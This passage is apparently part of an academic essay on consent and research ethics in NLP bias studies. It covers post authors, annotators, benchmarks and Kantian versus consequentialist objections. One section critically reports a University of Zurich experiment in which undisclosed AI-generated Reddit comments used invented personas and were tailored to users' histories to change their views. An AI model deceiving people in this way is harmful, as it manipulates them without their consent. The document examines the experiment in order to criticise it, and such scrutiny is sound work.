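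A similar arrangement for translation might include public standards for sentences that don't specify gender, and published tests of whether products meet them. Users would then decide only about their own messages. Public approval has difficulties, however. O'Neill mentions that a genetic database in Iceland used a two-stage process, and that critics objected to how its organisers conducted the public stage. A majority might also accept "he" for doctors, so the standards would have to protect people whom a popular default misdescribes.

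## Consent from the people whose words and labels make up bias data

Researchers who test translation software or a filter for bias need example sentences, labels for them, and often information about the sentences' writers. People supply all of this, sometimes without knowing it. A bias study can involve four groups of people, and one person may belong to several.

| Party | What researchers do | What the party could consent to |
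|---|---|---|
| Authors of collected posts | Copy, label and sometimes republish their words | Particular uses of those words |
| Annotators | Pay them to judge posts, many of them offensive | The task, its risks and later uses of their labels |
| People whose gender, ethnicity or other attribute matters to the study | Record or infer the attribute and compare groups | Recording or inferring it, and the purpose |
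| Groups named in the stereotypes | Collect and circulate claims about them | Unclear, since no member can decide for the rest |

Prabhumoye and colleagues applied respect for autonomy to the users of finished systems. Researchers have the same duty earlier, when they gather the data. Consent again means that a person who knows the relevant facts decides for herself.

### Respect for persons and public text

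The Belmont Report, which a US commission issued in 1979, has influenced research ethics around the world. It describes abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment became available. The report's first principle is respect for persons, which requires researchers to treat people as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is limited. The other two are beneficence, which concerns harms and benefits, and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

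Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. In *Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online edition, the commission argues that research subjects may need more information than patients do, because patients need treatment while volunteers take on risks they could avoid. It therefore suggests asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know. Similarly, people whose posts are in a dataset usually get nothing in return, whereas people who use translation software get a translation. By this reasoning, researchers owe the people who wrote the posts a fuller explanation than a software company owes its customers, but researchers seldom give them any.

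The reason is partly legal. US research rules cover living people when a researcher obtains data about them by interacting with them or intervening in their lives, or obtains private information that identifies them. Someone who downloads public posts usually does neither, so many university review boards consider this work outside their remit. *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021) cites a finding that fewer than 0.8 per cent of NLP studies published since 2006 had sought a board's approval. Most of those that did involved collecting or annotating data, and few involved scraping (automatically copying text from websites).

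Researchers often fail to mention consent even when they deal with people directly. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9 per cent of the papers involved collecting original data from people. Of these, 17.5 per cent reported obtaining consent and 25.8 per cent reported independent ethical review. Some researchers may have obtained consent without saying so. But 43.8 per cent reported consent at one conference and only 2.6 per cent at the other, which suggests that reporting depends heavily on what each conference expects.

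The legal definition depends on how a researcher obtains a post, whereas respect for autonomy depends on what its author decided. By posting publicly, she agreed to let strangers read her words. But O'Neill holds that people consent to an action only under some description, so she did not necessarily agree to have her words classified as an example of racial prejudice. Still, nobody needs permission to read or criticise a published opinion, and journalists and historians could hardly work if they did. Publishing a post seems to give others permission to read and discuss it, but not to use it in ways that expose the author or that she could not have expected.

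### What Twitter users expected

Rogers and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2018, of what Twitter users expected. The researchers ran it in July 2016, before modern chatbots, so it is evidence of past attitudes. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and focused on 268 who mainly used public accounts. Of these, 61 per cent had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. 43 per cent believed that researchers were not allowed to use tweets without permission, and 65 per cent said that they should not be able to.

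The respondents' discomfort depended heavily on what researchers would do with a tweet.

| If researchers used your tweet and … | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| analysed it along with millions of others | 21% |
| quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| analysed it along with only a few dozen others | 47% |
| told you afterwards | 50% |
| quoted it with your username | 56% |
| used it after you had deleted it | 64% |
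| never told you | 67% |

Most respondents did not object to research itself, but many disliked not being asked for permission. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53 per cent would agree, 14 per cent would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

These results weaken the argument that people who post publicly have given implied consent to research. Like companies, researchers should not rely on implied consent once they have reason to think that people's expectations are false. The survey is limited, however, because nearly all the respondents lived in the United States, and people who do online tasks for money may be unusually tolerant of research. Discomfort also does not prove wrongdoing, since a politician may dislike being quoted accurately.

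Researchers often try to protect authors by removing their usernames, but Rogers and colleagues warn that longer passages are almost impossible to anonymise because anyone can search for the exact words. A dataset can also preserve a remark after its author has withdrawn it. At the time, Twitter allowed researchers to share only the identification numbers of tweets, so anyone who downloaded a collection later could not retrieve tweets that their authors had deleted. This gave authors some control, but prevented other researchers from repeating a study on the same data.

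### Two bias studies from 2026

In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six language models for stereotypes about gender, race and religion, using 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Sun recruited three native speakers through Mechanical Turk to judge whether each post contained a stereotype, and kept only the posts on which all three agreed. A university board had approved the study.

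Before starting, the annotators read a statement that explained the purpose of the research and warned that some posts might be hostile or distressing. They could decline to answer or stop at any time "without penalty", and they consented by continuing to the task. The statement covered the main facts an annotator would want to know, but it is less clear how free they were to stop, because it offered payment for *completing* the task and did not mention payment for part of it. A worker who became upset after 40 minutes might have had to choose between carrying on and losing her pay.

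Sun reports no consent from the people who wrote the posts, but recognises that they have some claim, writing that public visibility "is not blanket permission to republish Reddit content". Sun therefore removed identifiers, quoted little, and did not release the collection for unrestricted use. These measures address the risk that someone will find an author by searching for her words, but not the other uses of her post. Three strangers agreed that it contained a stereotype, and Sun turned it into a test item with an alternative version about a different group. Three of the six models run on companies' own servers, so Sun also had to send those companies material based on the posts. An author might accept all this as normal for public writing, but Sun got permission from the university, not from her.

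For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) surveyed 103 German-speaking queer people, who gave explicit consent under European data protection law. They asked the volunteers which stereotypes they had encountered and turned the 430 replies into 387 pairs of sentences, such as "Gay men are weak" and "Straight men are weak". A model shows bias if it assigns the stereotype a higher probability. The researchers explained the study's purpose, warned the volunteers about its subject, and let them skip questions. No ethics board reviewed the study.

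The consent form told participants that their information would be "used exclusively for academic purposes" and kept only as long as the research required. But Morch and Braun published the sentence pairs under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use them with no time limit. They could reply that the pairs are their own work and contain nothing that identifies a participant. That is a fair answer to a privacy concern, but someone who agreed to help academics may still object to helping a company. Rogers and colleagues call it a loophole when researchers gain access to data for research and then release it for commercial use. The form also let participants withdraw consent at any time, but it is hard to see how the researchers could find and delete one person's answers in an anonymous survey.

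Morch and Braun collected a second body of text and reported no consent for it. To reduce bias, they trained the models further on newspaper articles and on posts from 11 servers of Mastodon, a social network. They gathered 2,770 posts containing words such as "queer", "trans" and "lesbisch", and kept 2,208. The training lowered the average bias score on the survey-based test by nearly 10 percentage points, though it raised the score of one model. The people who wrote the posts may well welcome the result. But many of them were probably writing about their own sexuality or gender for a sympathetic audience, so they have a stronger reason to expect to be asked first than most of Sun's Reddit authors do.

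Board approval and consent are separate safeguards. A board had approved Sun's study, while Morch and Braun had no such approval but let the people who knew the stereotypes from experience decide for themselves whether to describe them. Nobody asked the people who wrote the social media posts for consent in either study.

### Whether annotators are research subjects

Annotators are the easiest people to ask for consent, because researchers are already in contact with them. But researchers disagree about whether annotators count as research subjects. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in NLP, distinguishes annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors. The distinction has some basis in the US definition of a human subject, which concerns people *about* whom a researcher obtains information, whereas an annotator who marks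 a post as offensive gives information about the post.

This reasoning often fails in research on bias. Breitfeller and colleagues compared how offensive female and male annotators found the same remarks, and Sun required some annotators to live in the country that a post came from. When researchers use annotators' gender, nationality or experience to interpret their labels, they are studying the annotators too.

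Even purely technical labelling can harm the person who does it. McKee asks what protection developers owe to people who review disturbing material so that others can have a safer product. Labelling also raises a question of justice in the Belmont sense. The best judges of a stereotype about asexual women are often asexual women, so researchers who take their knowledge seriously also ask them to read insults about themselves. Consent lets each woman decide whether to accept this burden, but whether the burden is fair depends on what the researchers pay her and whether other asexual women benefit.

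### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers who scrape posts at least do not interact with the people who wrote them. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly joined discussions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. The team wanted to know whether language models could change people's opinions.

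The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The team checked the AI-generated comments before posting them from dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The accounts did not disclose that a machine had written them, and some used invented life stories. The invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the bots also adapted their arguments to what users had previously written on Reddit.

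The team told the forum's moderators about the study only after it was over, which Ho (2025) quotes the team as calling "part of a disclosure step". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance to society made such a study crucial even if it meant disobeying the rules. Willison quotes the moderators' reply that others had already studied the risk of manipulation extensively, and that there was no need to experiment on people who had not consented.

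The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from subjects only if this is truly necessary for the research, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards and sharing the results. Researchers must also distinguish between disclosure that would ruin a study and disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

The team's best argument is that the experiment had to be covert. People who know that they may be talking to a machine could argue differently, so an experiment with informed volunteers might not show how persuasive a hidden bot would be. But the Belmont commission says that it is often enough to tell volunteers that some features of a study will stay secret until the end, and the team could have recruited forum members on those terms. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and Administrata's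 *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* adds that they considered an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. An archive can't show how live users react to arguments written for them, so an experiment with volunteers would have been a closer substitute, though less realistic than the covert one.

The experiment also posed more than a minimal risk. Someone who had survived an assault might confide in a commenter who claimed the same experience, and later learn that the commenter was a program. The team could not know which readers would face this risk. Telling the moderators afterwards was better than telling no one, but the news might not reach people who had read a comment and left the forum.

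The team's plan also fails the generalisation principle, because it depended on users believing that they were talking to people. If every team with an important question about persuasion did the same, and told its subjects afterwards as good practice requires, forum users would soon suspect any moving personal story, and the plan would stop working. An experiment passes if its volunteers know that researchers are hiding something from them, because they then don't have this false belief.

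The university had approved the study and initially stood by that decision, though it had given the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said that the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Withholding the results denies the team a reward for what they did, but it also keeps the findings from the people they experimented on. The Belmont Report lists sharing findings among the things researchers owe to subjects they have not fully informed.

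### Knowing who people are

The most difficult conflict over consent arises in ordinary research on fairness. To find out whether a filter treats speakers of a dialect unfairly, researchers have to know which posts those speakers wrote. They can ask the people who wrote the posts, or infer it from names, places or wording. McKee writes that making AI systems fair to marginalised groups requires data from vulnerable members of those groups, but collecting it endangers their privacy and safety.

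Inferring people's gender can wrong them by assigning them the wrong one or by revealing something they had decided to keep to themselves. Hovy's rule of guessing gender only from highly reliable first names limits mistakes, but some reviewers may have left out their gender on purpose. Guessing from wording has the further drawback of relying on generalisations about how women write, which are the kind of generalisation that bias researchers set out to study.

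In *Introducing ELLIPS*, Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024) discuss research that tries to infer psychiatric illness, an especially sensitive attribute, from how people speak and write. They want researchers to make sure that people have clearly consented, even when the data comes from an earlier study, and to explain who will use the data and whether it will become public. They also warn that others could use such models to profile individuals. The models' guesses may be less reliable than they look. In research they cite, models reached F1 scores of up to 0.9 when separating people with one diagnosis from people with none, but scored no higher than 0.5 when telling several overlapping diagnoses apart.

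Asking people for consent avoids these wrongs, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Suppose 1,000 speakers of a dialect each write one harmless post. Some use few features of the dialect and others use many. The filter makes more mistakes on posts by the heavy users, who also trust researchers less.

| | Few dialect features | Many dialect features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
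| Wrongly flagged | 30 (5%) | 80 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| Writers who consent | 420 | 120 | 540 |
| Wrongly flagged among those who consent | 21 | 24 | 45 (8.3%) |

If the filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless posts in standard English, the true gap between the groups is 6 percentage points. In a study of the people who consent, the gap is 3.3 points. The filter looks fairer than it is because the people it treats worst are missing from the study.

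Inferring each writer's group also distorts the result. Suppose there are also 1,000 writers of standard English, and a program misclassifies a random tenth of each group. The measured gap is then 4.8 points, which is closer to the true gap than the figure from the study with consent. If the program misclassifies a random quarter of each group, the measured gap falls to 3 points, which is further from the true gap than that figure. Researchers therefore can't assume that inference without consent will give the more accurate answer.

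Suppose that obtaining a speaker's background information after she has refused to disclose it would give a better estimate of a filter's bias. A utilitarian would weigh the better estimate against the intrusion, and might well accept the intrusion if it led to a fairer filter. On a Kantian view, the researcher may not get around her refusal by obtaining the information another way, because this would use her merely as a means to a better statistic. The people whom the filter silences also have a strong claim, but it is against the platform that runs the filter, not against a fellow speaker who would rather not tell a researcher about her background. The platform should therefore look for evidence that does not require overriding her refusal.

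Researchers can often find evidence of bias without inferring anyone's attributes. The Belmont Report tells them to ask whether they need human subjects at all, and some tests for bias don't need any. Törnberg's pairs of messages in two dialects revealed a bias without requiring anyone to guess who had written them. Constructed sentences can't replace every study, because they can't show how often a filter makes mistakes about real posts. When researchers do infer an attribute, they can calculate totals for each group and then delete the individual guesses. This protects people from exposure but does not give them a choice.

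### Benchmarks built with consent

Another option is to build the test from material that people knowingly provide. A benchmark, or standard test, suits this because it needs far less data than a model does. Morch and Braun needed 103 people for theirs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and nobody could have asked everyone who wrote that text.

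Computer vision has gone furthest in obtaining consent. In 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing whether image systems work equally well for different people. The photographs show about 2,000 people from around 80 countries, who consented to this use, were paid, described their own characteristics instead of leaving annotators to guess, and can withdraw their images. FHIBE shows that a company can build a varied international dataset with consent if it is willing to pay for it.

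Consent is in some respects harder to handle for text than for photographs. A photograph of one person mainly concerns that person, who can ask for its removal, but a sentence about a stereotype concerns a whole group, and a story about discrimination often includes a relative or colleague who has not consented. Withdrawal also conflicts with anonymity, as in Morch and Braun's survey, because researchers can delete a participant's answers only if they can tell which ones are hers. They could give each participant a random code to quote later, so that she can withdraw without giving her name.

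Consent can improve what a test measures. Morch and Braun also translated WinoQueer, an American benchmark based on a survey of 295 LGBTQ people, into German. Only 3.8 per cent of its 45,540 pairs concern non-binary people, compared with 26.4 per cent of the entries in the new survey-based collection. The models preferred the stereotype in 49.3 per cent of the translated pairs, almost exactly half, and in 56.3 per cent of the new ones. Morch and Braun think translation may lose the phrases German speakers usually use to express these prejudices, but they acknowledge that the small and uneven sample may explain part of the difference. Some identities have so few pairs that the results are almost useless. For genderfluid people, the average standard error is about 27 percentage points, so a score of 46 per cent can't be distinguished from strong bias in either direction.

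Volunteers are also a selected group. Morch and Braun recruited through university mailing lists and queer social media, so they probably missed people who hide their sexuality, whose experience of prejudice may be the worst. A benchmark built with consent has the same problem of missing people as the filter study, although its makers can state openly whom they reached. The consent also covers only the benchmark, and a model that does well on it may still have learned from billions of words that nobody gave permission to use.

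### Who could consent for a group

One of the German sentences says that asexual women are just prudes. The participant who reported it could consent to the use of her own experience, but not on behalf of all other asexual women, who also have an interest in how the sentence is used. Morch and Braun acknowledge that someone could misuse their collection to reproduce the stereotypes in it.

On Pugh's account, to consent is to waive a right, so a group could consent only if it had a right to waive and some way of deciding to waive it. Most groups named in stereotypes have neither a membership list nor a leader. If researchers polled asexual women and 70 per cent approved of the data collection, it is hard to see how they could waive anything on behalf of the other 30 per cent. Requiring the agreement of every group a stereotype mentions would be worse, because men could then block a study of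 the belief that men make better managers.

It seems better to say that groups do not give consent in the strict sense, but that researchers should still consult them. Rocca and colleagues interpret autonomy as a reason to involve patients, their communities and their associations in deciding what research is for. Community members can tell researchers which phrases hurt, which uses they fear, and whether the problem is worth studying at all. Some communities, such as Indigenous nations with their own governments, can do more than advise, because they have accepted ways of making joint decisions. A council's permission to record a language still does not replace the consent of each person recorded.

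Consultation can easily become a formality, and a group may have good reasons to refuse to take part in a project. McKee gives the example of developers who seek pictures of people from racial minorities to make image recognition less biased. The improved systems can then be used for predictive policing, which harms the same minorities, so someone who expects this can reasonably prefer a system that recognises her badly.

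The *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a 2019 declaration by a group of scholars, defends this kind of refusal. Talat and Blodgett describe it as calling for "consentful" inclusion, which means that researchers should respect people's wish to stay out of a dataset as well as their wish to be in it. Talat and Blodgett connect it to a wider complaint that work on bias ignores whether people can refuse to take part in the training or use of a technology. They add that people without meaningful ways to consent may work against a technology to regain some control.

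This position corrects a common assumption in work on bias, that the remedy for a group's absence from the data is always to collect more. It is most convincing for individuals, who can decline to contribute their posts, labels or experiences, and researchers can respect this without asking why. It is less clear what a group's refusal would require. If half the speakers of a dialect want better filters and half want researchers to leave them alone, honouring the refusal would deny better filters to those who want them. Researchers can respect both by working only with those who agree, provided they don't present the results as true of the whole group.

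Refusing to provide data can also harm people if companies treat a lack of data as a lack of bias. Suppose that most speakers of a dialect decline to take part in tests, and a platform applies its filter to their posts anyway. By declining, they have not consented to having their posts wrongly removed. If the platform can't test how well its filter works for them, it should not assume that it works well. It could let the filter only suggest removals in that dialect and leave the decision to moderators who understand the dialect.

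## Objections from consequences, power and culture

Respecting people's refusals can leave others worse off. In the dialect filter example, a study limited to speakers who had consented made the filter look fairer than it was. A platform that trusted the study might leave the filter unchanged, and the speakers it harms most would keep losing posts. A consequentialist would question whether the consent rule had benefited those speakers.

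### Rules that may help nobody

The general objection is clearest in the notation that Card and Smith use. According to act consequentialism, the best act a* is the one with the best expected consequences:

a* = arg max E[v(c) | a], for a in A

A consequentialist compares all the available acts and chooses the one with the best expected outcome, which is the average value of everything that could follow from it, weighted by probability. A deontologist rules out some acts before anyone compares consequences. This makes the expected outcome worse if the best act is among those ruled out, and otherwise makes no difference. So a rule fixed in advance can never improve on a perfect calculation of consequences.

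Card and Smith also object that fairness measures ignore the future. A consequentialist can add up the value of each period, multiplying the value t periods from now by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, results a century from now count as much as today's, and when it is 0, only immediate results count. Relying on a fairness measure alone amounts to setting γ at 0. Suppose that retraining an abuse filter reduces welfare by 10 units this year and adds 3 units in every later year. The total is −10 with γ at 0, so the platform should not retrain the filter, but with γ at 0.9 it is −10 + 27 = 17, which makes retraining worthwhile.

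The measures also cover only the people a system judges. Equalising loan approvals could open credit to people whom banks have long turned away. A new borrower might start a business that helps the neighbourhood, or might borrow too much and be ruined. Card and Smith want regulators to consider all of these effects before they approve a fairness rule.

A Kantian would answer that a speaker's refusal stands even when a researcher has a good use for the information, because consent is not a method of producing welfare. The argument about A also assumes that whoever chooses can calculate correctly and impartially. The Zurich team thought its question important enough to justify breaking a forum's rules, but people who gain from an experiment are poor judges of whether it justifies the burden on others, so removing some of their options may well improve the outcome.

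Prabhumoye and colleagues recommend deontology partly because its rules spare researchers from tracing every consequence, but both of their principles require predicting some consequences. Informed consent requires telling people what will probably happen to them, and Hooker's version of the generalisation principle depends on how people would react if everyone did the same.

Card and Smith acknowledge difficulties with consequentialism, the most serious of which is how to value outcomes. Nobody has a reliable way of comparing one person's well-being with another's, let alone of estimating well-being in a future that may never exist. Adding up welfare also hides how it is distributed. They conclude that no way of valuing outcomes will be acceptable to everyone, and that arguing for a particular one is a political act.

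Consequences are also hard to predict, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. If we judge people only by what they had reason to expect, we may excuse those who understand the world badly. Consequentialism could also require people to give away nearly everything they own. Critics often add that it would permit killing one patient to save five. Card and Smith reply that nobody would want such a policy after considering all its consequences. They are probably right about a policy people know about, but their reply doesn't explain what is wrong with a single secret killing.

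### Combining rules with consequences

Rule consequentialists evaluate sets of rules instead of single acts. In Card and Smith's notation, the best set of rules π* is

π* = arg max E[Σ γᵗ v(sₜ₊₁)], for π in Π

where Π contains the possible sets of rules, sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after step t, and people choose each act by following π. In some versions, the best rules are those that would do the most good if nearly everyone internalised them.

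Like the generalisation principle, rule consequentialism involves imagining that a way of acting has become general. A rule consequentialist then asks whether the results would be good, while Hooker asks whether the agent's reasons would still hold. The answers can differ. For example, a company that openly uses a biased CV screener because it is cheap passes Hooker's test. A rule consequentialist would compare a world where employers may do this with one where they must correct their screeners. The second is probably better, because women would have more reason to train for good jobs.

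Supporters of rule consequentialism argue that individuals often misjudge the best act, and that shared rules help people coordinate. Critics reply that it makes little sense to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. A rule consequentialist can defend a strict rule about consent because research depends on trust, but would have to abandon it if a looser rule did more good in the long run. Prabhumoye and colleagues concede that such theories combine some benefits of deontology and consequentialism. This weakens their case for deontology, because a researcher who wants clear rules could also get them from rule consequentialism.

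Kim and colleagues combine rules and consequences differently. They treat maximising utility as a third requirement, and compare an act only with alternatives that satisfy the generalisation principle and respect autonomy. An agent *a* with reasons C may do A only if

◇ₐ ∀A′( E(C(a), A′(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a)) )

A′ is any alternative act, and u is the expected total utility for everyone affected. E(C(a), A′(a)) means that *a* could do A′ in these circumstances and that doing so would satisfy the other two principles. The formula requires that *a* can rationally believe that no permissible alternative would do more good. An agent whose reasonable forecast is wrong has still acted rightly.

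Suppose that a platform wants to find out whether its filter is biased, and has four options.

| Option | Expected benefit | Satisfies the other two principles |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly read private messages to infer users' backgrounds | 100 | No |
| Ask volunteers, and test matched sentences | 80 | Yes |
| Test matched sentences only | 60 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | Yes |

An act utilitarian would read the messages. Someone who applied only the generalisation principle and respect for autonomy could choose any of the other options, including doing nothing. Kim and colleagues' hybrid requires the platform to ask volunteers and test matched sentences. This partly answers the complaint that rules help nobody, because the platform must do as much good as the rules allow. But it produces 20 fewer units of benefit than reading the messages, and the hybrid would still forbid reading them if the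 difference were a million. Some deontologists let a rule give way when enough is at stake, but the hybrid has no such threshold.

Kim and colleagues derive the third requirement from the universality of reason. An agent who thinks happiness valuable in itself must think it valuable for everyone, and must pursue it in a way that any rational agent would choose. Concluding that the agent should maximise the *sum* of happiness takes a further step. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues allow that it might be more rational to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, following Rawls.

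The choice between these standards matters for the company with the biased screener. Suppose the screener gives men 100 jobs that equally qualified women would otherwise have had. The men gain about as much as the women lose, so total welfare barely changes, and the money saved could be enough to justify keeping the screener if only the total counts. If women have fewer other offers, the worst-off applicants are probably among the women the screener rejected, so Rawls's standard would favour correcting it.

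### Who controls the technology

A Kantian and a consequentialist could both approve of a system without considering who controls it. Talat and Blodgett describe several critics who think research on bias overlooks this question. Pratyusha Kalluri argues that asking whether a technology is fair distracts from how it distributes power. Anna Lauren Hoffmann warns that fairness methods may fail to produce justice if researchers ignore the society around a system. Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson object to emotion recognition software because it relies on the old idea that people's inner nature shows in their bodies, and because it extends surveillance even when the software seems fair.

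A hypothetical call centre uses software to monitor its workers' voices and docks the pay of anyone who sounds irritated. The software is equally accurate for every accent, and the company explains it fully to applicants before they sign a contract. The plan passes Hooker's test because the software would still work if every call centre did the same, and the workers have agreed to it. Yet it gives managers new power over the workers, and nobody consulted them about whether such software should exist.

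A Kantian could first question whether the workers' consent is valid. Hooker and Kim hold that valid consent requires a realistic alternative, which workers may not have once every call centre uses the software. More generally, a Kantian can draw on Kant's political philosophy to assign duties to institutions. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant held that everyone has an innate right to freedom, meaning independence from being constrained by another person's choice, and that people need public law to secure their rights. A legislature might therefore have to ban monitoring that leaves workers at their employer's mercy, and a company might have to give workers a vote before it buys the software.

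This answer is good, but it adds to the two principles. Hooker's test can apply to a company, because a company has plans and reasons. But an unequal distribution of power may result from thousands of separate decisions, each made for acceptable reasons, so there may be no single plan to test. Duties on institutions also need someone to enforce them, and the critics could reply that powerful companies influence legislatures too.

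Prabhumoye and colleagues hoped that ethical principles would help researchers decide which problems deserve attention. But they end each of their four case studies by proposing a better system, such as a filter that explains its decisions or a voice assistant with a mode for children, and never consider doing without one. Their principles allow for that option, since every available plan for a system might fail to satisfy them. Card and Smith explicitly include not deploying an automated system among the options.

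### Universal norms and Kant's idea of a person

Institutions that operate across borders need norms that people in different cultures can accept. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend the possibility of such norms by pointing out that organisations such as the United Nations assume it, but that assumption could be false. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

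Even unanimous agreement would not show that the norms were right. Kim and colleagues consider it a fallacy to infer what people ought to do solely from what they do or believe. In their example, dishonesty is not ethical just because few people are honest. They also point out that some societies have generally condoned slavery. A Kantian should not rely on agreement anyway, because if a vote could establish a duty, a vote could also abolish it. The UN is better evidence for the more modest claim that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree on working rules, and an international research association may need little more than that.

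A universal principle can also require different acts in different places. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap can be acceptable where other drivers expect it but is dangerous where they don't. Respecting a user's decisions about her own messages may require translation software to ask her about "-sensei" in Japanese and about aunts in Hindi. Disagreement about the principle itself is harder to explain this way. In some communities, people expect families or elders to make decisions that informed consent assigns to the individual. A defender of consent can reply that individuals may defer to their elders, but this still makes the individual the final authority, which is the point in dispute.

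A principle worded to cover everyone can also be applied to only some people. Card and Smith mention a history of philosophers who thought that some classes of people did not count or were not fully rational, and cite the Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills. In his essay *Kant's Untermenschen* ("Kant's subhumans", 2005), Mills brought this charge against Kant himself. Kant had ranked the races in his essays and lectures, with white people at the top. His ethics bases people's worth on their capacity to reason, so Mills argued that Kant's "persons" did not fully include non-white people. On this reading, Kant's racism was consistent with his ethics, which he had never meant to protect everyone equally.

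Many Kantians reply that Kant's principles apply to all rational beings, so his racism contradicts them and readers can use them to condemn it. Kleingeld has argued that Kant changed his mind in the 1790s, when he dropped the racial hierarchy and criticised colonialism. Others doubt that he changed his mind so completely. Even if he did, he had published the Formula of Humanity in 1785 while still believing in the hierarchy, so stating a universal principle did not prevent him from ranking people by race. Mills himself later proposed a "black radical Kantianism" that would use respect for persons against racial injustice.

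Researchers can also exclude people without meaning to. They decide what users must know by imagining what a reasonable person would want to be told, and they apply Hooker's test by imagining how people would react. If they always imagine someone like themselves, they may overlook speakers of other dialects. Consulting those speakers partly solves this, but the researchers must first notice whom they have left out.

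### What the 2021 authors admit

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They think a right to privacy would deal with some questions better than respect for autonomy does. For example, if enough volunteers share their posts and state their sexuality, a researcher can train a classifier to guess the sexuality of people who never took part. Everyone in the training data has consented, but the guesses may intrude on the privacy of people who have not.

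They also leave out interactional fairness, which concerns whether people are treated with respect, dignity and politeness. They suggest judging systems that generate language by this standard, partly because it can increase users' trust and satisfaction. This consequentialist reason is risky because a courteous system that hides its uncertainty may win trust it doesn't deserve. A deontologist could say that we owe people respect whether or not it makes them like a product.

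Prabhumoye and colleagues think consequentialism may be more helpful for autonomous AI systems, because it isn't clear what rights and duties such systems have. They would base recommendations on "what leads to the most responsible use of the technology". But this requires an account of what makes a use responsible, and a deontologist would start with the duties of the people who make and use the systems.

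The most basic gap in the generalisation principle and informed consent is that they offer no settled way to choose among ethical theories, or even among deontological rules. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan et al., 2021) proposes using several theories at once. A researcher rates an act by the standards of deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, favours acts that do reasonably well by all three, and rejects any act that is completely unacceptable by one. Secretly reading private messages to measure a filter's bias might have good consequences, but a deontologist would probably find it unacceptable, so the researcher would reject it.

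This method can't settle cases where every option is unacceptable by some standard. If reading the messages were the only way to discover that a filter was silencing thousands of people, a consequentialist might find it unacceptable *not* to read them. Asking experts doesn't help much either, because they are divided. In a survey that Jin and colleagues cite, 25.9 per cent of professional philosophers endorsed deontology, 23.6 per cent consequentialism and 18.2 per cent virtue ethics.

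### Ethics review, checklists and what researchers do

Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that ethical research is "not merely a checklist", but checklists have become important to how the field handles ethics. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted a code of ethics in 2020. In 2021, the conference of its North American chapter, NAACL, introduced ethics guidelines and had a separate committee examine papers that reviewers had flagged. Two other large conferences adapted the guidelines that year. The ACL's Responsible NLP checklist also guides authors on matters such as the treatment of annotators.

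The first round of review at NAACL led to many disagreements, according to Rogers and colleagues. Some researchers thought the new review was unnecessary because US university boards already covered the same issues. Rogers and colleagues replied that those boards are discouraged from considering the long-term impact of research, which is what Card and Smith most want people to consider. Laws and university rules also vary, so without a minimum standard the ACL might have no grounds for refusing a paper whose authors had disregarded people's privacy but broken no local rule.

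Rogers and colleagues proposed a checklist for datasets, on which authors can state that they used the data with the consent of its creators or copyright holders. Authors can instead state that the material was in the public domain, or argue that they had a legal basis for proceeding without consent, such as research in the public interest. Because consent is only one of several acceptable answers, this is a weaker requirement than the duty that Prabhumoye and colleagues describe.

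Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) found in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* that, before these reforms, researchers had sought a review board's approval for fewer than 1.3 per cent of NLP papers since 2016. At CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, about 35 per cent of papers mentioned a review board or consent form, although far more of those papers involve experiments with users. Santy and colleagues examined 58 NLP papers closely and found only one in which researchers had sought approval for a whole system, and one in which they had sought it for reusing existing data.

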